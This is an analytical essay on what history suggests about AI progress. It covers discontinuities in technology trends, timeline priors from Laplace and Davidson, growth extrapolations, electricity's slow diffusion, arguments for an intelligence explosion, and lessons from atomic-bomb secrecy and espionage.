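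The 1919 flight was a leap in the transatlantic speed record but not in aviation. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liner averaged in 1909, but early aircraft could fly only hundreds of feet. Speed and range both improved over the next sixteen years, but the gains in speed didn't affect the record until an aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic without landing. John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in a modified bomber, about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record rose suddenly to reflect all those gains. Grace estimates that if the Wrights' aircraft had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships.

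An intercontinental missile has to be fast to cross an ocean at all, because it coasts for most of its flight. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its greatest range is v²/g, where v is its launch speed and g is gravitational acceleration. The existing transatlantic record was 288 knots, set by a propeller airliner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the first missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots horizontally to avoid a hundred-year jump, and at that speed it would have landed within 300 kilometres. Crossing even the narrowest part of the ocean takes about 7,000 knots. So even if rockets improved gradually, the first one to cross the Atlantic had to beat the record more than twentyfold, unless aircraft had already reached similar speeds.

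An observer could have predicted the jump in the transatlantic speed record by following rockets and aircraft separately. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, and the formula gives the speed at which they could cross an ocean. As rockets approached that speed, a jump was coming, although the record itself showed no sign of one. Grace makes this argument in hindsight, when it is easy to know which two trends to compare.

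The atomic bomb offered no similar trend to watch, because even physicists generally thought such a weapon impossible a few years before it was used. It is also a weaker precedent for AI than people sometimes assume. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky compare AI to the nuclear chain reaction, in which a pile of uranium passes quickly from nearly inert to extremely reactive. The 7,000-year leap in explosive power seems to have a different cause, the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, so it isn't evidence that AI progress will take off like a chain reaction.

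### From a list of jumps to a base rate

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so smooth technologies were less likely to enter its sample. Grace writes that the 32% figure "could at best inform an upper bound" on the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump. The count of trends is also somewhat arbitrary, because one event can cause a jump in several overlapping measures. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the twelve trends with a large robust jump, and the *Great Eastern* for two. The figure could also be too low, because the group examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

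To get a fairer sample, Sempere later took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. Working mostly from encyclopedia entries, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called the jumps in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) "big". He then guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50, which he rounded to about 10%. Leaving out printing, the big jumps came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology's beginnings, whichever was later. That implies a roughly 1% chance of a big jump each year for a technology that will eventually have one, or about 0.1% for a technology that may never have one.

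This matches AI Impacts' annual figure, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Sempere counted from 1750, while some of AI Impacts' series go back thousands of years, and his estimate depends on the guess of one third.

An AI Impacts researcher who commented on the survey partly checked it against eight technologies that the group had also investigated. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the eight, all large and robust, which is close to a third, though eight cases are weak evidence. The researcher also noted that categories such as robotics are very broad. Even if jumps are rare, a broad field will probably contain one, and many jumps would be irrelevant to safety. For example, a jump in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

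Another commenter thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress nearly useless, because a researcher with enough archives and hindsight can find some measure on which almost anything looks continuous. The commenter proposed asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and for the way they made decisions. European shipbuilders improved their ships over centuries, for example, but the effects on the Aztecs were sudden. Sempere replied that he had not looked for smooth measures, and that he had counted wartime radar as a discontinuity even though it went through several versions. He defended his count but did not answer the point about effects. For a government, the important question is whether it can react in time, and a legislature may be too slow even when a technology improves smoothly on its developers' measures.

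The two sides also adjusted the figure for AI in opposite directions. Sempere raised it to about 30%, partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, and said the adjustment wasn't principled. A critic accepted 24% as the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but put the chance of one just as AI reaches human level well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility of being wrong. The critic argued that a jump at one particular point is less likely than a jump at some point, that decades of effort had used up the easy discoveries, and that nobody could name anything in AI comparable to the new physics behind the bomb. The first reason is sound regardless of one's views on AI. The other two depend on the state of the field, and AI's own record is more direct evidence about them than the history of ships.

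### What AI's own record shows

AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no jump of ten years or more in either. The best chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that drew wide attention to neural networks in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Ten years of progress is a very demanding threshold in a field as fast as AI. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. It estimated that this "time horizon" had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, a 2,250-fold leap, as large as the atomic bomb's in the worked example, would equal about four years of progress and would not appear on AI Impacts' list. One of Sempere's commenters similarly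 calculated that a secret American project that had spent $1 trillion on AI, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power. Recent jumps in AI are therefore measured in months of progress, and a few months can represent a large change.

Sudden jumps are also hard to measure. In January 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. At the trend rate of one doubling every 131 days, that increase should take about five and a half months, so Opus 4.6 was roughly three months ahead of the trend. But METR's tests had too few long tasks to measure it well, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.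 Across that range, the model could be anywhere from two months behind the trend to more than thirteen months ahead.

The clearest recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 in exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons showed the two models level because testers used an earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

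Epoch AI could not establish a similar jump in finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, heavily audited software that people had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. As with the atomic bomb, whether there was a leap depends on what one measures. The trend for exploiting flaws is also little more than a year old, so AI Impacts' judges might well not have counted a departure from it as robust.

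Observers also disagree about what caused the jump. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that the model was on trend given its greater size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in the trend. If that is right, outsiders could get some warning of the next jump by watching how large a model each company can train, much as an observer in the 1950s could have watched rocket speeds.

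AI has had changes of pace as well as single jumps. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI assistance caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In November 2026, nostalgebraist suggested in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that Anthropic may instead have got the same benefit from training models to reason at length that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress on a general index of capability roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced such models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. These explanations imply different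 futures, because a one-off gain from a training method will not repeat, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep raising the pace.

AI progress looks less dramatic in daily work than in test scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from test scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI saw internally and 41 times what Google saw. A jump in test scores may therefore have a delayed or much smaller effect in the workplace. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, so the size of the next jump may be even less certain than that of the last.

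## Can history tell us when advanced AI will come and how fast it will spread?

A government preparing for AGI would like to know when it will arrive and how long it will then take to change the rest of the economy. Neither can be estimated from counts of sudden jumps. For the arrival date, researchers have looked at how long scientists took to reach other ambitious goals. For the speed of spread, they have mostly looked at electricity, which American factories took about forty years to use well.

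### Forecasting from failure alone

Suppose someone knows only that researchers have been trying to build AGI since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field of AI, and that they have not yet succeeded. This person can make a forecast using a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace imagined an observer who has seen the sun rise N days in a row and knows nothing else about the universe. If the observer initially considered every possible daily chance of sunrise equally likely, the chance of a sunrise tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

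After seventy years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives about a 12% chance that it will arrive in the next decade. Under the rule, the chance of success in the next year after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2), which is 1/72 after seventy failed years. The chance of ten more failures is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81, or about 88%.

Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), found two serious faults in this calculation. Applied in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten, though ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how much time counts as one attempt. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance for the first decade falls to 83%, and if each lasts a month,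 it rises to 99%.

### Starting from past research goals

Davidson instead used the history of other research goals to choose a more sensible chance of success in the first year, then lowered it with each failure, much as Laplace did. The result is a "prior", a degree of belief held before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson calls it "semi-informative" because it uses a little history but nothing about how AI works.

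If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then in the simplest version the chance for the next year after n years without success is 1/(N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice was N = 300, which gives even odds of success within about 300 years of starting. After 70 years without success, the chance for the next decade is 10/379, or 2.6%.

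Seventy failures cut Laplace's estimate from 1/2 to 1/72, but Davidson's only from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who thought from the start that AGI would be very hard has learned little from its absence so far. Davidson concludes that a very low forecast must come mainly from that initial belief, and that decades of failure alone can't justify one.

Davidson based the first-year chance on four reference classes.

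| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of serious scientific fields | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | About ten, of which he expected fewer than 0.5 to succeed within ten years | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
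| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts' data on how long they stay unsolved | About 1/170 |

Davidson considered all four arguments weak. The first class resembles AGI most, but its 11 examples are all successes, so the sample is selected on the outcome. The cautious estimate is meant to allow for this. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. He weighed the classes by judgement rather than formula and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

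The start date is also debatable. Davidson considered 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. His formula gives these chances of AGI in the decade after 2026:

| First-year chance | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 27% | 12% | 2.6% |
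| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| 1/100 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| 1/300 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

The start date matters a lot under Laplace's rule but much less when the first-year chance is low. With a 1956 start, lowering the first-year chance from 1/50 to 1/1,000 changes the estimate about eightfold, and the first reference class allows both values.

A sceptic could argue for a much earlier start date because people have always tried to automate their work. Starting in 5000 BC with a first-year chance of 1/300 cuts Davidson's forecast for AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. He replied that far less invention happened in a year of the ancient world than in a modern one. When he weighted each year by the world's population, all the years before 1956 counted as only 168 modern years, and the forecast rose to 2.9%.

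Instead of counting each year as an attempt, Davidson also tried counting proportional increases in the total work of AI researchers or in the computing power used for the largest systems. Because both were growing fast, many attempts fitted into the years before 2036. His central forecast for AGI by then rose from 4% to 8% when he measured researchers' work and to 15% when he measured computing power. He then weighted the versions, allowed for the possibility that AGI can't be built, and settled on 8%, though plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%.

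One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an online explainer, thought the approach useless because nobody can identify a "first trial" of AGI or give it a sensible probability. Davidson accepted that treating research as a series of independent attempts is unrealistic. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of two. That is a reasonable defence of the formula, but the first-year probability it depends on is still a guess.

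### What the count of years leaves out

Davidson asked when someone isolated since 1956 should expect AGI if each year they learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI did not yet exist. His forecasts therefore ignored what AI systems can do. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but by November 2026 it made them look too low.

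That month Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all predicted that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI is close to what Davidson means by AGI. A first-year chance of 1/300 now gives a 1/370 probability of AGI in 2027, or about 0.3%. Raising that to 50% would require evidence about 370 times as likely if AGI is coming in 2027 as if it is not.

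The group's own forecasts show how quickly such evidence can change. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier. The forecasters preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, assuming that the gain doubles at regular intervals. A 1.5-fold speed-up, for example, is a gain of 0.5, so one doubling would make it twofold. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would have raised the overall pace of progress to at least 1.7 times its past rate. When METR published its estimate of the pace at Anthropic, the forecasters interpreted it as implying a speed-up of that size.

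They then ran several extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the automated researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Because the methods share evidence, each further one that agrees adds less support than an independent one would, as with studies of physicists in the same war. Several start from METR's estimate, and others use Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated or its staff's reports of how much AI helps them.

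METR's estimate is uncertain. Its team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of a doubled pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. At 1.1, there would be little reason to expect an automated researcher in 2027. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration is real and compounds, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

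The prior now matters much less than how people interpret this evidence. A first-year chance of 1/100 gives odds for 2027 about six times as high as a chance of 1/1,000 does, but two informed people can easily differ a hundredfold over what METR's findings and the latest models imply. Davidson's method is most useful when nobody has such evidence, such as at the start of a technology's development. For AI in 2026, it mainly shows how much a forecast of imminent AGI depends on recent observations.

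### Curves fitted to thousands of years of growth

Another way to estimate a date from history is to extrapolate the growth of the world economy. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. Over most of that period, growth sped up as the economy got bigger. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years, and output becomes infinite on a fixed date. The model's median estimate for that date was 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that steady growth may not last.

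In a second report from 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson gave a reason why AI might bring the acceleration back. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If AI could do people's work, societies could restore the loop by turning output into computers instead of children. Davidson thought 30% annual growth, about ten times the recent rate, was plausible this century if AI could do this work.

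Critics distrust the curve partly because the figures for ancient output are little better than guesses, and partly because the industrial revolution may have been a single change rather than one stage of a smooth acceleration. World growth has also been slower since the 1970s than it was in the 1960s, whereas on the curve it should have kept rising. A good fit to the past isn't much reassurance either, since a similar curve for ship sizes fitted well and forecast badly. The growth record therefore can't show when AGI will arrive. It offers some support for the claim that output could accelerate once AI replaces workers, but that support comes more from Davidson's loop than from the fit.

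### Why electricity took forty years

The history of electricity suggests that a finished technology can take decades to change an economy. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David compared computers with electric motors to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau's summary of David's work, reports that by 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric light had reached 3% of American homes and motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Motors did not supply half of that power until the 1920s. From 1919 to 1929, annual productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points.

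The delay came mostly from the design of factories rather than from the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners stacked the floors to keep the shafts short and put machines where the shafts ran. At first, most owners gained little from electricity because they replaced only the steam engine and kept everything else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor ("unit drive"). Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order the work required, and repair one machine without stopping the rest.

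An owner usually had to build a new factory to get those gains, and the old one still worked. In a passage that *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* reprints, David blames "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Growing industries that needed new buildings anyway, such as tobacco and transport equipment, adopted the new layout first. Owners who waited often had good reason to, so better motors alone would not have hurried them much.

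The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this reasoning to AI in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will affect society only as people turn new methods into products and then learn to use those products well, and that each stage has its own speed limit. The last stage, when organisations and laws change, may be the slowest because it needs collective action. They expect the transformation to take decades. They still consider AI a major technology, and their category of "normal" technologies includes electricity.

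Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguishes deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which happens as people put it to productive use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, too quickly for anyone to have reorganised their work around it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. A majority of American doctors reported using AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing notes, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures predate the models of 2026, and they are better evidence for the distinction between deployment and diffusion than for any estimate of how long diffusion will take.

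The factory comparison also has a weakness, because a new factory was expensive and took years to pay for itself, whereas a company can try a new AI model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but argue that habits, organisations and regulations still change slowly. Their example is American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the prediction of slow diffusion and the claimed speed limits. It objects especially to the idea that safety worries could keep people from using advanced AI for decades.

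Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss another limit, which applies while developers are still improving a product. Developers of a self-driving car or an agent that books travel have to learn from its failures in real situations. This takes time, and many people will not want to use the product while it still fails.

If diffusion determines when a technology's benefits arrive, it may also determine which countries benefit most. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite as an influence, argues this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding studied three industrial revolutions and concluded that the advantage went to the country that spread a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, whereas many accounts of national power credit the country that dominates the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century,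 Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by training large numbers of mechanical engineers and using machine tools across many industries. Japan later led in parts of electronics without overtaking the United States.

On this view, a government that wants to gain from AI should train many people to apply it, even if another country builds the best model. But three revolutions are a small sample, and the United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant resources. The advice also assumes that a lead in AI does not make it easier to extend that lead. If the leading company's models speed up its own research, a country that waits to adopt them could fall further behind each year.

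### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, it imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 running ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not think any faster, so it would be much like living through the century at its actual pace but being awake for only 100 minutes a day.

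The thought experiment illustrates a claim based on trends in computing. At the time, AI developers were increasing the computing power available to run models about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of computing was doing about ten times as much work as the year before. Together, the two trends increase the amount of AI labour 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

Forethought says that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times as fast as human research effort, but this exaggerates the gap because it divides AI's annual growth rate of 2,400% by the human rate of 4%. AI effort doubles about 4.6 times a year and human effort once every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as often. Forethought's argument depends on how far total effort would rise once AI matches human researchers, so the larger figure is not essential to it.

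Ten times the research effort would produce less than ten times the progress, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, Forethought calculates that a century of progress in a decade needs research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, close to doubling every year. Its conservative scenario assumes that developers can't make their largest training runs any bigger and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Even then, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

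The most serious objection is that research requires experiments as well as thought. Scientists need laboratories and have to wait while cells grow and patients respond to drugs. If experiments are essential and can't be hurried, more thinking helps less and less. Forethought allows for this by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold. It adds that AI could design far better experiments and reuse old data, and that fields such as mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth of progress on their own.

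The last reply defends the claim partly by changing its meaning. The century from 1925 brought penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear power as well as advances in mathematics. A decade with a hundred years of progress in mathematics and ten in medicine would be extraordinary, but it would create different problems from those in the thought experiment. The 10,000-fold allowance is also a judgement, since there is no past case in which thinking became abundant but laboratories did not.

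### What has happened by 2026

Spending on AI is growing much faster than factories' use of electric motors did. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has been growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. At the 2026 rate, revenue multiplies by ten in about 13 months, while the share of factory power that came from electric motors took some twenty years after 1899 to do the same. Much of the acceleration comes from Anthropic, whose revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Revenue is better evidence of use than a count of users, but it does not show whether customers have reorganised their work.

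Hours of use are more informative than the number of users. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, reports that 40% of US adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by only about 0.1 to 0.9%. Revenue from AI has multiplied several times since 2024, so the share of hours has probably risen a good deal. Even so, OpenAI's and Google's own staff were using AI for much shorter tasks in 2026 than test scores had suggested.

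Weak productivity growth today does little to settle the argument. National statistics from 1905 would have shown almost no benefit from electricity, although it was well on its way to transforming manufacturing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay, and Forethought expects the main acceleration only after AI matches human researchers. Weak growth now is therefore about equally likely on either view. A rapid rise in productivity across many industries in the next few years would be strong evidence against a transformation that takes decades.

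The two views differ more sharply over AI research. Anthropic's doubled pace is far short of the tenfold acceleration across all technology that Forethought describes, and METR measured it mostly on tasks with clear answers. But METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. AI that helps human researchers build better AI is a step toward that, though it does not yet improve itself.

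Reports of how much code AI writes are weaker evidence of such a step. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has analysed why a large rise in Anthropic's code output could come with a much smaller gain in research. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the researcher could at most double their research output, however much code the AI produced. METR's estimate largely avoids this problem because it is based on how quickly the models improved.

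AI companies also face few of the obstacles that slowed electrification. They use the models they build, their staff understand the technology, and they are growing so fast that they have little existing equipment to protect, much like the tobacco factories that adopted unit drive early. AI companies can adopt AI quickly even if hospitals or courts adopt it slowly. Drug development would be a harder test of Forethought's claim, because researchers must still wait for patients to respond in trials, however quickly AI proposes the drug.

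## What has the early atomic age taught AI researchers?

If AI companies can speed up their own research, a lead of a few months could soon be worth a great deal, and governments would have to decide whether to race for it, share it or stop a rival from getting it. American, British and Soviet leaders faced similar choices over the atomic bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) covers how scientists and governments built it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers the attempts to place it under international authority, which failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima.

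| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | The German chemist Otto Hahn discovers nuclear fission |
| April 1939 | Germany starts a secret nuclear project |
| July 1941 | A British committee's MAUD report finds a uranium bomb feasible |
| June 1942 | Germany decides against an all-out effort |
| September 1942 | The United States gives its bomb programme top priority and puts General Leslie Groves in charge |
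| July–August 1945 | The United States tests a bomb, then destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| December 1945 | Stalin agrees to a United Nations commission on atomic energy |
| March 1946 | An American committee completes the Acheson-Lilienthal Report |
| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan, and the Soviet Union answers with its own |
| December 1946 | Ten countries vote for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstain, which amounts to a veto |
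| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |

According to the online post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, diplomats kept negotiating until the Soviet atomic test. But the American government had given up hope of an agreement by mid-1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that both sides were by then negotiating mostly for propaganda.

### What the spies brought home

The bomb required a few brilliant ideas and a vast amount of ordinary work, which Ord calls "insight" and "grind". At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people and cost 0.4% of US national output. Scientific work made up only 8% of its total cost.

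Soviet spies stole a great deal of insight into how to build a bomb. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, noted that the latest documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, two months after the British finished it. In March 1943 Soviet physicists learned from a spy, possibly the physicist Klaus Fuchs, that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium. They had thought this impossible because they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and the material that slows neutrons. Once they knew it was possible, they almost immediately found the right arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice. They also learned that reactors make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. By October 1945 they had a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb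 from Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. By common estimates, spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

Ord uses this record to argue against one plan for AI, in which the leading project builds more powerful systems first and spends its lead on safety just before reaching general intelligence. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he argues, the key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. The lower figure fits the MAUD report, and the upper one fits plutonium, which Americans isolated in early 1941. Rivals would then be close behind, so researchers must work on safety while they develop the AI.

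The history supports the first half of this argument better than the second. The Soviet Union had the bomb's design in 1945 but did not test a bomb until 1949, because it still had to find uranium and build production plants. The United States therefore kept a four-year lead even though its secrecy failed almost completely. Four years would be enough time for a good deal of safety work.

The argument therefore depends on how much grind remains for an AI developer that has stolen the insight. Ord's conclusion fits AI in 2026 better than it fits the bomb. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, so a thief who copies the file has the finished product, whereas Soviet spies could bring home only the plans. The thief would still need chips to run the model and to train the next one. Leads in AI are also short. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, Anthropic's best model in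 the spring of 2026 was only about four months of progress ahead of OpenAI's, so a leak after two months would cut that lead in half.

One objection is that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and that it had unusual advantages. Many Western intellectuals sympathised with communism, and the Soviet Union was an ally in the war. Its recruiters found that physicists responded better to appeals to the good of the world than to offers of money. Ord sees some merit in this objection, but guesses that spying will go on working, partly because people who believe in openness may have their own motives to leak.

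### Who secrecy kept in the dark

Grace thinks secrecy probably slowed the German project. The best evidence for this is that Fermi's measurement of carbon went unpublished and German scientists got their own measurement wrong. But Ord reports that Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for carbon in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. If they missed that article, they might have missed Fermi's too if he had published one.

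Secrecy could also alert a rival. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals. After the war, Groves published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, to define what scientists could discuss. In the second edition, he cut a sentence about a problem that had stopped reactors. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the cut that the problem was important.

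The most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it would work. Before Hiroshima, a government that paid for a bomb programme risked spending a fortune for nothing, and the MAUD report had underestimated the cost of a uranium plant more than fortyfold. Once Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked, the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

AI companies give away the equivalent secret whenever they release a model, because rivals learn that such a model can be built, even if they don't know how the company trained it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have nothing comparable to the public release of a general and improvable capability. Even when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it announced that the model existed.

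Zaidi and Dafoe focus more on how secrecy affected the American government. In late 1945 Groves was telling officials that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves's estimate prevailed because security rules stifled the people who disagreed, and he could tell his critics that they lacked the secret facts. Secrecy also hurt military planning. In January 1946 planners drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven.

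The three studies are consistent because they consider keeping secrets from different groups. Secrecy may have hurt Germany, which apparently learned little by spying. It only delayed the Soviet Union, and it misled American officials about their own position. An AI company that applied these lessons would guard its weights closely but let outside experts see what its models can do. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic provided some of this outside scrutiny, despite the redactions.

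### The plan to give up the bomb

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of Los Alamos, led the consultants who drafted its report. They thought that inspectors alone could not prevent countries from building bombs, so they proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own all the world's uranium production and run every dangerous plant. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would start far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the report stresses that enforcement relied on openness and cooperation rather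 than immediate punishment.

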